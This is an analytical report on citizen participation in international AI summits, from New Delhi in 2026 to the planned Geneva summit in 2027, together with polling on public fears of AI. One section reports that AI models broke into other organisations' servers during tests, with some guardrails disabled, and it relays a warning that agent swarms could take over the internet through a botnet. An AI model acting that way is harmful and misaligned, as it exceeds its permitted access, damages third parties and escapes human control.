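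EPFL's 20 proposals have no such destination. EPFL calls them a working basis for academic, institutional and political debate, and Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise in all of Switzerland's language regions. The Belgian members had better access to government. The foreign minister opened their first weekend, and the state secretary for digitalisation answered their questions during the second. But EU negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act by then, so the members' request to treat deepfakes as a high risk came too late to change it.

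## New Delhi, 2026: an open summit and a dispute over who was heard

India opened the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the first of the summits to be held in the Global South and the first to admit people without an invitation. Hundreds of thousands of people came, but the organisers kept most of them out on the day that national leaders and chief executives spoke. Critics doubted that open admission had given anyone much influence.

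### The agenda and the declaration

The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras", or principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or working groups. The groups covered skills and work, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy efficiency and resilience, access to computing power and data, and economic development. More than 100 countries took part in them, according to *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an official briefing from the Press Information Bureau. India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs, as the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted.

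Safety was therefore the subject of one working group in seven, whereas it had taken up most of the programme at Bletchley. The words "safety", "risk", "human rights" and "privacy" do not appear in the final declaration, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published in full as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The section that corresponds to the safety working group is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the signatories acknowledge the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry, and they recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. India was still working on safety and related subjects at home, where it was setting up an AI safety institute and had selected 13 projects on problems such as bias and transparency.

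The signatories use the word "voluntary" ten times. They "take note" of most of the summit's products, including a charter on access to AI and principles for retraining workers. In diplomatic language, "taking note" of something means neither endorsing nor rejecting it.

The declaration was easy to sign. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations at the close, the embassy's list has 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. China and Russia signed, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused in Paris. A BBC journalist pointed out at the closing press conference that the American delegation had strongly rejected global governance of AI, so its signature probably reflects how little the text required. Britain had objected in Paris to a lack of practical clarity on governance, but the New Delhi text is hardly clearer.

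The summit led to investment pledges more than to rules. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, put the pledges at over $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion for technology start-ups, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argued that France and India had both treated their summits as trade events meant mainly to attract investment. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, whereas in New Delhi the Indian government asked them to share data on how people use AI and to improve their models in more languages.

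### The case for access

The Indian government justifies its agenda by arguing that most of the world's people are far from the frontier of AI and first need to be able to use it. The Press Information Bureau's briefing describes access to computing power, data and infrastructure as very uneven, and gives Indian examples of what wider access can do. Farmers can ask about a government payment scheme through a voice chatbot that works in 11 regional languages and handles more than 20,000 questions a day. Start-ups and researchers can rent subsidised computing power for less than 100 rupees an hour, which the government says is under half the global rate.

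A model may pass every safety test and still be useless to a farmer who doesn't read English. The Bletchley summit had no roundtable on languages or access, so a host that wanted to reflect the needs of people in poorer countries would have had to change the programme.

But access doesn't give people control over the systems that governments and companies use on them. A month before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, warned that "democratising" AI could be reduced to providing more computing power and a chatbot for everyone. They cited India's earlier digital programmes, in which algorithms that decide welfare claims have cut people off from benefits with little accountability. Two apps, Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe, also dominate the public payment system meant to reduce dependence on large technology companies.

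Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, one of Deshmukh's co-authors, took the argument further in a panel discussion at the summit. According to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), she called openness as a driver of adoption "quite a dangerous frame" for the Global South because it diverts attention from other investments these countries may need. She also feared that their people would end up testing models built elsewhere. Her objection and the government's argument concern many of the same people. A farmer may learn about a payment from a chatbot and then lose it because of an algorithm. The working groups' official themes offered more help with getting that information than with the lost payment.

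### Which public?

Some polls suggest that Indians share their government's optimism. *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) reports on an online survey that Ipsos ran in March and April 2026 with 23,532 people in 32 countries. Nearly 80% of the Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 71% thought that AI's potential benefits to society far outweighed its environmental costs, compared with 34% of Americans and 26% of Canadians. The head of Ipsos in India said the findings fitted the vision the government had set out at the summit.

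However, all 1,000 people whom Ipsos (2026) interviewed in India belonged to the country's top socio-economic class, and the company acknowledged that they gave a more urban view. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of Indians face to face as part of a survey of 25 countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports much less enthusiasm in India. The table gives some of its results, along with the percentages who did not answer, which are from the Pew Research Center (2025). The first four columns are about the growing use of AI in daily life.

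| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 49% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 43% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
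| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

People in poorer countries were often less worried than Americans, but there were large exceptions. Brazilians were almost as worried as Americans, while South Koreans, who are far richer than Indians, were the least worried of all. Kenyans and Swedes were equally likely to be mainly concerned (31%). India stands out mostly for how many people had no opinion. Among Indians who had one, about 26% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited.

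The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and 79% of Indians said AI made them excited while 63% said it made them nervous. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have felt both. Pew made people choose one answer, and 39% chose "equally both". Sampling would also make Ipsos' respondents more excited about AI. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and an online survey in India reaches many such people but misses most of those who have never heard of AI.

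Even the wealthier Indians had worries that a summit could have addressed. In the Ipsos survey, 58% thought AI could replace their job, and 83% wanted companies to have to disclose when they use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that nervousness about AI rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. The summit addressed jobs through the working group on skills, but the signatories offered only training and voluntary principles, and made no promise on disclosure. India went further on its own, with new rules meant to help users tell AI-generated content from real content.

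Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest figure in the survey. Since a third of them had heard nothing about AI, many were probably expressing general trust in their government.

### The public consultation

The Indian government asked the public for ideas earlier than some previous hosts had. From 6 to 30 June 2025, almost eight months before the summit, anyone could send suggestions about its themes, priorities and outcomes through a government website. MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) shows 645 submissions.

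One contributor, Sanjiv Shrikant Mantri, thought the most serious effect of AI would be "loss of jobs and opportunities for one generation". He wanted the government to train these people to build applications based on their knowledge of their industries. Another contributor wanted smart boards in every high school, with video lessons at up to one and a half times normal speed, as well as martial arts classes. A third only described the summit's aims, in the style of a press release. Mantri sent a second submission, about AI in industry, so the 645 submissions came from fewer than 645 people.

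Before the summit, officials said the consultation had helped shape the working groups' themes. The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’* reports that they cited over 600 "citizen responses", consultations with more than 500 organisations, and brainstorming sessions in cities such as Oslo, Tokyo and New York. The consultation came early enough to have had some influence, but the government does not appear to have published an analysis of the submissions, so outsiders cannot tell which themes came from the public. Mantri's proposal resembles the declaration's passage on reskilling, but officials in most countries would have thought of reskilling without it.

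The consultation was also tiny for a country of 1.4 billion people. The French consultation had drawn 11,661 participants and let them vote on each other's proposals, which gave at least a rough idea of what was popular.

### Open doors and a closed day

The official count of 600,000 participants may include people who came on several days more than once. At the press conference, the minister also celebrated a Guinness World Record for involving 250,000 students. A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, said India's approach to AI was rooted in citizen empowerment and *Jan Bhagidari*, or people's participation, according to Asianet Newsable.

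Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office who had been to many AI conferences, said the summit was the first that had "included the community in any considerable way". She called this revolutionary and was glad to see students and "aunties" there. Kapoor, on the same panel, admitted that she had first thought there were too many people. A visitor from the UN Foundation told Devex she had very much enjoyed talking to young Indians in the corridors, but Priya Vora of the Digital Impact Alliance thought the event had reinforced some of the divisions between sectors.

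Nelson also criticized the summit's timing, which coincided with Lunar New Year and Ramadan and probably kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that she found it paradoxical that a summit open to all gave civil society no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, 19 February, when the heads of the large technology companies were there. Her own panel, the only one made up entirely of women, was held in a distant room as the last session of the last day.

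*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. Jeni Tennison, whose organisation had set up the People's Panel in London, wrote in the Deccan Herald that most attendees were shut out that day, so the restriction was evidently not aimed at campaign groups in particular. Security is a likely reason, since some 20 world leaders were at the summit. But the organisers could have checked a few dozen representatives beforehand and given them seats.

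Tennison's organisation helped write the 2023 open letter that called Bletchley a missed opportunity, but she now thinks that summit came closest in the series to securing concrete commitments and bringing the advocates of AI face to face with their critics. The few civil society groups admitted sat at roundtables with ministers and company heads, and she sees their influence in the official summary of the discussions. Groups that want to change a summit's text may gain more from a seat in small discussions than from access to a very large exhibition.

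The visitors had little chance of changing the declaration in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated among EU governments before the summit opened. It begins in almost the same words as the final version but leaves the number of countries blank.

Vaishnaw's remarks at his press conference were the closest thing to an official reply. He called the government "very open-minded" and said it believed in taking feedback, but he was addressing journalists and did not mention the complaint about civil society. He also accused the opposition Congress party of trying to disrupt the summit.

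### Who ran the sessions

The closed day matters more because critics were not prominent during the rest of the week. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined the programme's 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%. That leaves roughly 200 events for universities, charities, international bodies and everyone else.

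Gupta also searched the programme and found "innovation", "growth" and "scale" throughout, while "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenaries. Gupta called this a rough analysis, and speakers can discuss discrimination in a session whose title doesn't mention it. The point about rank is harder to answer, because chief executives had their own roundtable and a prominent place beside national leaders, while unions, human rights groups and marginalised communities had no comparable event.

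In Amnesty International's *Global/India*, its research director Erika Guevara Rosas said that world leaders had praised India's technological progress while the summit glossed over the government's use of facial recognition, mass surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty had found in 2024 that an automated system in the state of Telangana excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support. Guevara Rosas wanted binding prohibitions and ways for the public to shape policy, and said that serious engagement with affected communities had been "woefully absent from the start".

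Most Indians would probably not describe their government this way, given that 89% trusted their country to regulate AI. This doesn't refute Amnesty, because thousands of people who lose their food rations are a tiny part of the Indian population, and a national survey could miss them almost completely. Human rights groups may be most useful at a summit when they speak for people whom the majority overlooks.

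### MAP-AI

The largest effort to bring such groups to New Delhi was Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes companies and human rights groups, ran it with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. They paid for about four dozen academics and civil society experts, mostly from the Global South, to travel to the summit. Hickok and her co-authors, who complained about the closed day, all work for these two organisations and had spent almost a year trying to get civil society into the summit.

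According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, close to 300 academics and civil society participants met on 16 February to share research and prepare for the week. The organisers thought the main summit largely lacked the critical discussions held at this meeting. The next day, more than 400 people from over 55 countries attended a meeting that the Indian government recognised as an official satellite event. They discussed how to assess risks in local conditions, how people harmed by AI could get redress, and how poorer countries could gain computing power and data without becoming dependent on a few suppliers.

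The published breakdown of the second meeting covers 360 people. Civil society groups sent 144 of them, foundations 55, governments 46, companies 37 and universities 36, and most of the rest came from think tanks, international bodies and industry associations. The breakdown has no category for members of the public. North Americans made up 22%, more than Africans (18%) or Latin Americans (7%), even though the programme was meant to give the Global South a stronger voice. Google, Amazon and Airbnb were among the sponsors.

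The organisers used their own networks to find the people whose travel they supported, which was sensible for their purpose. An expert on welfare algorithms can tell an official which clause would protect claimants, but she answers to her employer and her funders, and no claimant chose her. A group of claimants chosen by lottery would have known much less about policy but much more about what happens when a payment stops. The official programme before the summit had the same limit, as IndiaAI, the government body behind it, invited governments, universities, companies, charities and professional associations to propose events but did not list individual citizens.

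MAP-AI's organisers joined two of the summit's expert groups and say they helped shape the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. The only evidence for this influence is their own account, and companies that wanted customers in India already had a good reason to make their models work in more languages.

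## Public alarm in 2026 and the plans for the Geneva summit

By the end of September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, 73% of Americans in a poll had said they were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and the heads of two leading AI companies wanted development to slow down. By then, the Swiss government had already announced the theme of the Geneva summit.

### The September warnings

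The warnings followed several incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had hacked into the start-up Hugging Face's servers, and called it a "significant security incident". Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents would do this with every safeguard in place, but the targets were real organisations.

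In the second week of September, an Anthropic employee resigned and publicly warned of possible doom. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed that companies needed to slow down, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, described this as the week the AI safety debate reached the wider public.

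Others disagreed. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in his own company. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. President Trump argued that slowing down would give China an advantage.

Amodei and Altman had both attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, and much of what they now wanted resembled its agenda. Amodei called for democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, wanted an American law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi had moved the summits away from these subjects.

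### How much of the alarm was new

The Pew Research Center published its latest figures on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay. They showed that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, while 9% were more excited than concerned. According to the dates that Roser gives, Pew surveyed its 3,488 respondents from 22 to 28 June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the hacking, so the figures were not a reaction to that news. The share who were mainly concerned had also hardly changed since 2024.

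Other surveys found a clear rise, but most of that evidence also dates from before September. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults for Bentley University in early May, and nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor noted that attitudes in this survey had been improving for two years before that.

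Pew's figure may have stayed flat while Quinnipiac's rose because only Pew's poll offers a middle answer. Someone with mixed feelings who went from slightly hopeful to slightly worried could have kept choosing the middle answer in Pew's poll but would have switched sides in Quinnipiac's.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated the question after the warnings about rogue agents. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The two-point fall in the harm figure since March is within the margin of error, so the warnings had no visible effect on these expectations. This is perhaps unsurprising, since few people would connect a botnet with their own use of a chatbot.

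The belief that AI is developing too quickly was also widespread months before Amodei wrote his essay. In a May poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, 71% of Americans said so (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls used different panels, so the lower figure doesn't mean that opinion had softened.

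It is harder to tell how fear of extinction changed. When Quinnipiac asked Americans "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The closest earlier figure comes from a YouGov online poll of 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, which found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Overall concern was therefore already high before the events of 2026, at least in Britain. The larger share of "very concerned" answers in the American poll could be due to the news, or to differences between the countries or the questions.

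Some of the increase probably came in September. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in response to that week's warnings. After polling Americans from 18 to 21 September, it reported that concerns in the US were "rising quickly". On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The warnings seem to have added to a worry that was already common, and to have affected views of extreme risk more than views of everyday life.

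### Worries in Britain

The British surveys of 2026 deal more with deception, data and work than with agents. When the ONS repeated its questions about AI in June, 81% of adults said AI could make it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake, 77% chose the use of personal data without consent, and 63% chose a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). The same three harms ranked highest in 2023. The share choosing fake news has since risen by 13 points, overtaking the share choosing personal data, which rose by five.

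Among British adults, 41% thought AI could have no positive effect on their lives, and only 29% chose better access to learning, the most commonly selected benefit.

Fears about work are mostly about the economy as a whole. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and that six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created. One in five thought it would cause civil unrest. Many were especially worried about young people, and nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

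Far fewer people expected to lose their own jobs. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that one in three adults thought AI could endanger their job, close to the 32% of workers the ONS found in 2023. Among adults under 50, it was nearly half. The university's Work Foundation also found that 54% were worried about employment in general, 13 points more than a year before. AI is only part of the reason, since employers were making redundancies and real wages had begun to stagnate.

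People who use AI still seem to worry about it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite their concerns, especially about privacy and trust. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who use AI daily were worried about it. Three in five Britons are also not fans of the AI giants, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

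### Misuse, autonomous agents and jobs

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

These are nearly the same two risks, misuse and loss of control, that the British government had chosen for Bletchley. Critics of that summit contrasted such risks with present-day harms, but "human misuse" in Quinnipiac's poll could cover both. A person who picked it might have been thinking of a fraudster who clones a relative's voice or a government that tracks its opponents, which already happen, or of a terrorist who designs a virus, which would be a catastrophe. A summit host therefore can't tell from the 52% whether respondents would prioritize present-day harms or biological weapons.

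The contrast also became less useful that summer, when AI models broke into other organisations' computers. Loss of control is no longer only a prediction, even though nobody died and the models' developers had weakened the safeguards. Much of the fear about jobs, on the other hand, is about the future. In Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%.

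Many people hold both fears at once. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the American government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. Since the two groups add up to about 160%, at least six in ten adults must have given both aims a high priority. This fits the results of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction.

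Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, for example, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and he brought up *The Terminator*. He also felt that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.

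Respondents didn't have to choose between aims, so the importance ratings can't show which aim people would give up first. But respondents didn't simply approve of everything on the list. About half of adults thought it highly important to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with China. Most gave a high rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Respondents put control and workers well ahead of innovation and competition with China, the two aims that governments most often give as reasons for moving fast.

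### Slower, but how?

When Quinnipiac offered respondents four positions on what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The total of 77% is higher than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but the first question was about what companies should do and the second was about the present pace. Someone who finds the pace about right might still accept a delay for safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. This is stronger evidence than the support for testing that pollsters found in 2023, because respondents were told that development might slow.

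Most Americans agreed with Amodei and Altman about the pace of development, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. A promise by these leaders to slow down voluntarily is therefore unlikely to satisfy many people. 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails.

In his essay, Amodei promised independent evaluators the same access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. No company had promised as much at a summit. But Anthropic still decides whom to admit, whereas most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted standards that companies would have to meet.

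### Party differences

American Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about AI, mostly about how serious the danger is. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans had become more confident than Democrats, although overall confidence had stayed at about 46%.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes the longest comparison, from 2023 to 2026. Concern about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026). The table shows where the parties stood in the summer and early autumn of 2026. The figures on serious risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

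| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers, August) | 44% | 56% |
| Want strict regulation of AI (Rutgers, August) | 62% | 57% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by 24 points on how serious the risks of AI are, but by only five on strict regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties also gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers. Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

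One likely reason for the change is that a Republican president has clearly favoured fast development, and many voters follow their party's leaders on subjects they don't know well. If so, opinions could shift again under another president. But about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast even though Trump opposed a slowdown. At the next summit, an American delegation that rejects any limit on the pace of AI would be at odds with most Democrats and many Republicans.

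### How much it matters to voters

A concern can be widespread without having much influence on how people vote. AP-NORC asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI, so its results rank those aims against each other but not against inflation or health care. When the ONS asked British adults in June 2026 about the most important issues facing the country, they most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%). These percentages are higher than those for most worries about AI, although some people who named the economy may have been thinking partly of AI's effect on jobs.

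In the United States, data centres for AI had become a prominent issue in several major races before the midterm elections, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Voters who cared about AI had trouble finding a party to support. Among adults, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president opposed regulation but doubted that the Democrats would do better.

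Politicians therefore have only a weak incentive to act. They know that most people want AI under firmer control, but they have little reason to fear losing an election over it as long as voters see no difference between the parties. Voters have even less influence over a summit, since only the host country's citizens elect its government.

### The Geneva agenda

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's exhibition and conference centre. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The hosts' two priorities are to use AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

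The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced these plans on 14 August, after the July incidents but four weeks before Amodei's essay and before the September polls by Quinnipiac and AP-NORC. The hosts designed the framework to stay open to developments in a fast-moving field, so they could still add a session on rogue agents or the pace of development without giving up the theme.

The theme is broad enough that almost any programme would fit it. "Safe use" could mean tests of frontier models, as at Bletchley, or advice to small businesses on choosing a chatbot. The announced priorities don't mention workers, though a session on jobs could come under "prosperity for all".

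The Swiss office calls its two priorities complementary, and they often are, because people are more willing to use a product they trust. But they conflict when a safety test delays a new model, which is the case Quinnipiac asked about. The 86% who supported independent standards even if development slowed were Americans, and the Swiss public may think differently. In EPFL's survey of French-speaking Switzerland, however, 63% were highly concerned about AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable. A host that wanted to reflect public opinion would have to say which priority comes first when they conflict.

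The Federal Council has appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She was director-general of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She is to help shape the summit's scientific and international position and its practical focus, bring in high-level participants, and encourage initiatives that might come out of it. She has long experience of getting governments to cooperate on expensive science, which could help if they want to pool their work on testing AI models. It less obviously prepares her for disputes over unemployment or personal data.

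In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a separate process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and chose Geneva for its first meeting in July 2026 and New York for its second in 2027. The Dialogue is open to all UN member states under a resolution they adopted together, whereas attendance at each summit depends on an invitation from the host. Governments can therefore use the Dialogue to raise subjects that the Swiss leave off the summit's agenda. The difference is small for ordinary people, who have to rely on others to speak for them at both.

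### Channels for citizens

In the months before the summit, the Swiss government is planning a series of events called Road to Geneva, including thematic meetings and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisers can announce their events on the summit's website. Campaign groups, such as those that the MAP-AI programme brought to New Delhi, will therefore be able to contribute before June. The announcement of 14 August lists the same kinds of participants for the summit itself, along with international organisations, but doesn't mention members of the public who represent only themselves.

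Citizens could still take part if a university or charity held a panel chosen by lottery and announced it as part of Road to Geneva. EPFL is an obvious candidate because Marcel Salathé hopes to repeat its assembly nationally, though the official plan does not include this. There is enough time for a smaller event, since Connected by Data organised the People's Panel in London in about six weeks.

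The panel's timing matters more than its size. If Swiss officials circulate a draft declaration before the summit, as happened with the New Delhi text, a panel that reports in June will be too late to affect it, but one that reports in early spring might be in time.

Nothing in the announced plans requires the hosts to respond to what they hear in the consultations. Swiss law offers a few general ways to seek a response. Anyone, including foreigners and minors, may petition the authorities, who must take note of the petition, though the constitution doesn't require them to reply. A member of parliament can submit an interpellation, a formal request for information that the Federal Council must answer, normally by the next parliamentary session. It could ask what the government did with a citizens' panel's recommendations. A popular initiative forces a national vote, but campaigners have up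 to 18 months to collect the 100,000 signatures and the vote comes much later, so it can't affect a meeting in June 2027.

The simplest solution would be for the Federal Council to promise, before a panel meets, that Gianotti will publish a reply to each recommendation before the summit and give reasons for any she rejects.

If governments agree in Geneva to test AI agents together, or to slow the development of the most powerful models, they will have done what most Americans in these polls wanted, but it may be hard to tell whether public opinion influenced them. Amodei, Altman and other company leaders asked for much the same thing in September, and they have far easier access to ministers. Jobs would be a better test of the public's influence. Eight in ten Americans wanted their government to protect workers, while the company leaders' September proposals covered evaluators, safety tests,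 chip exports and coordination between countries. If the Geneva programme features retraining or compensation prominently, pressure from the companies is a less likely explanation.
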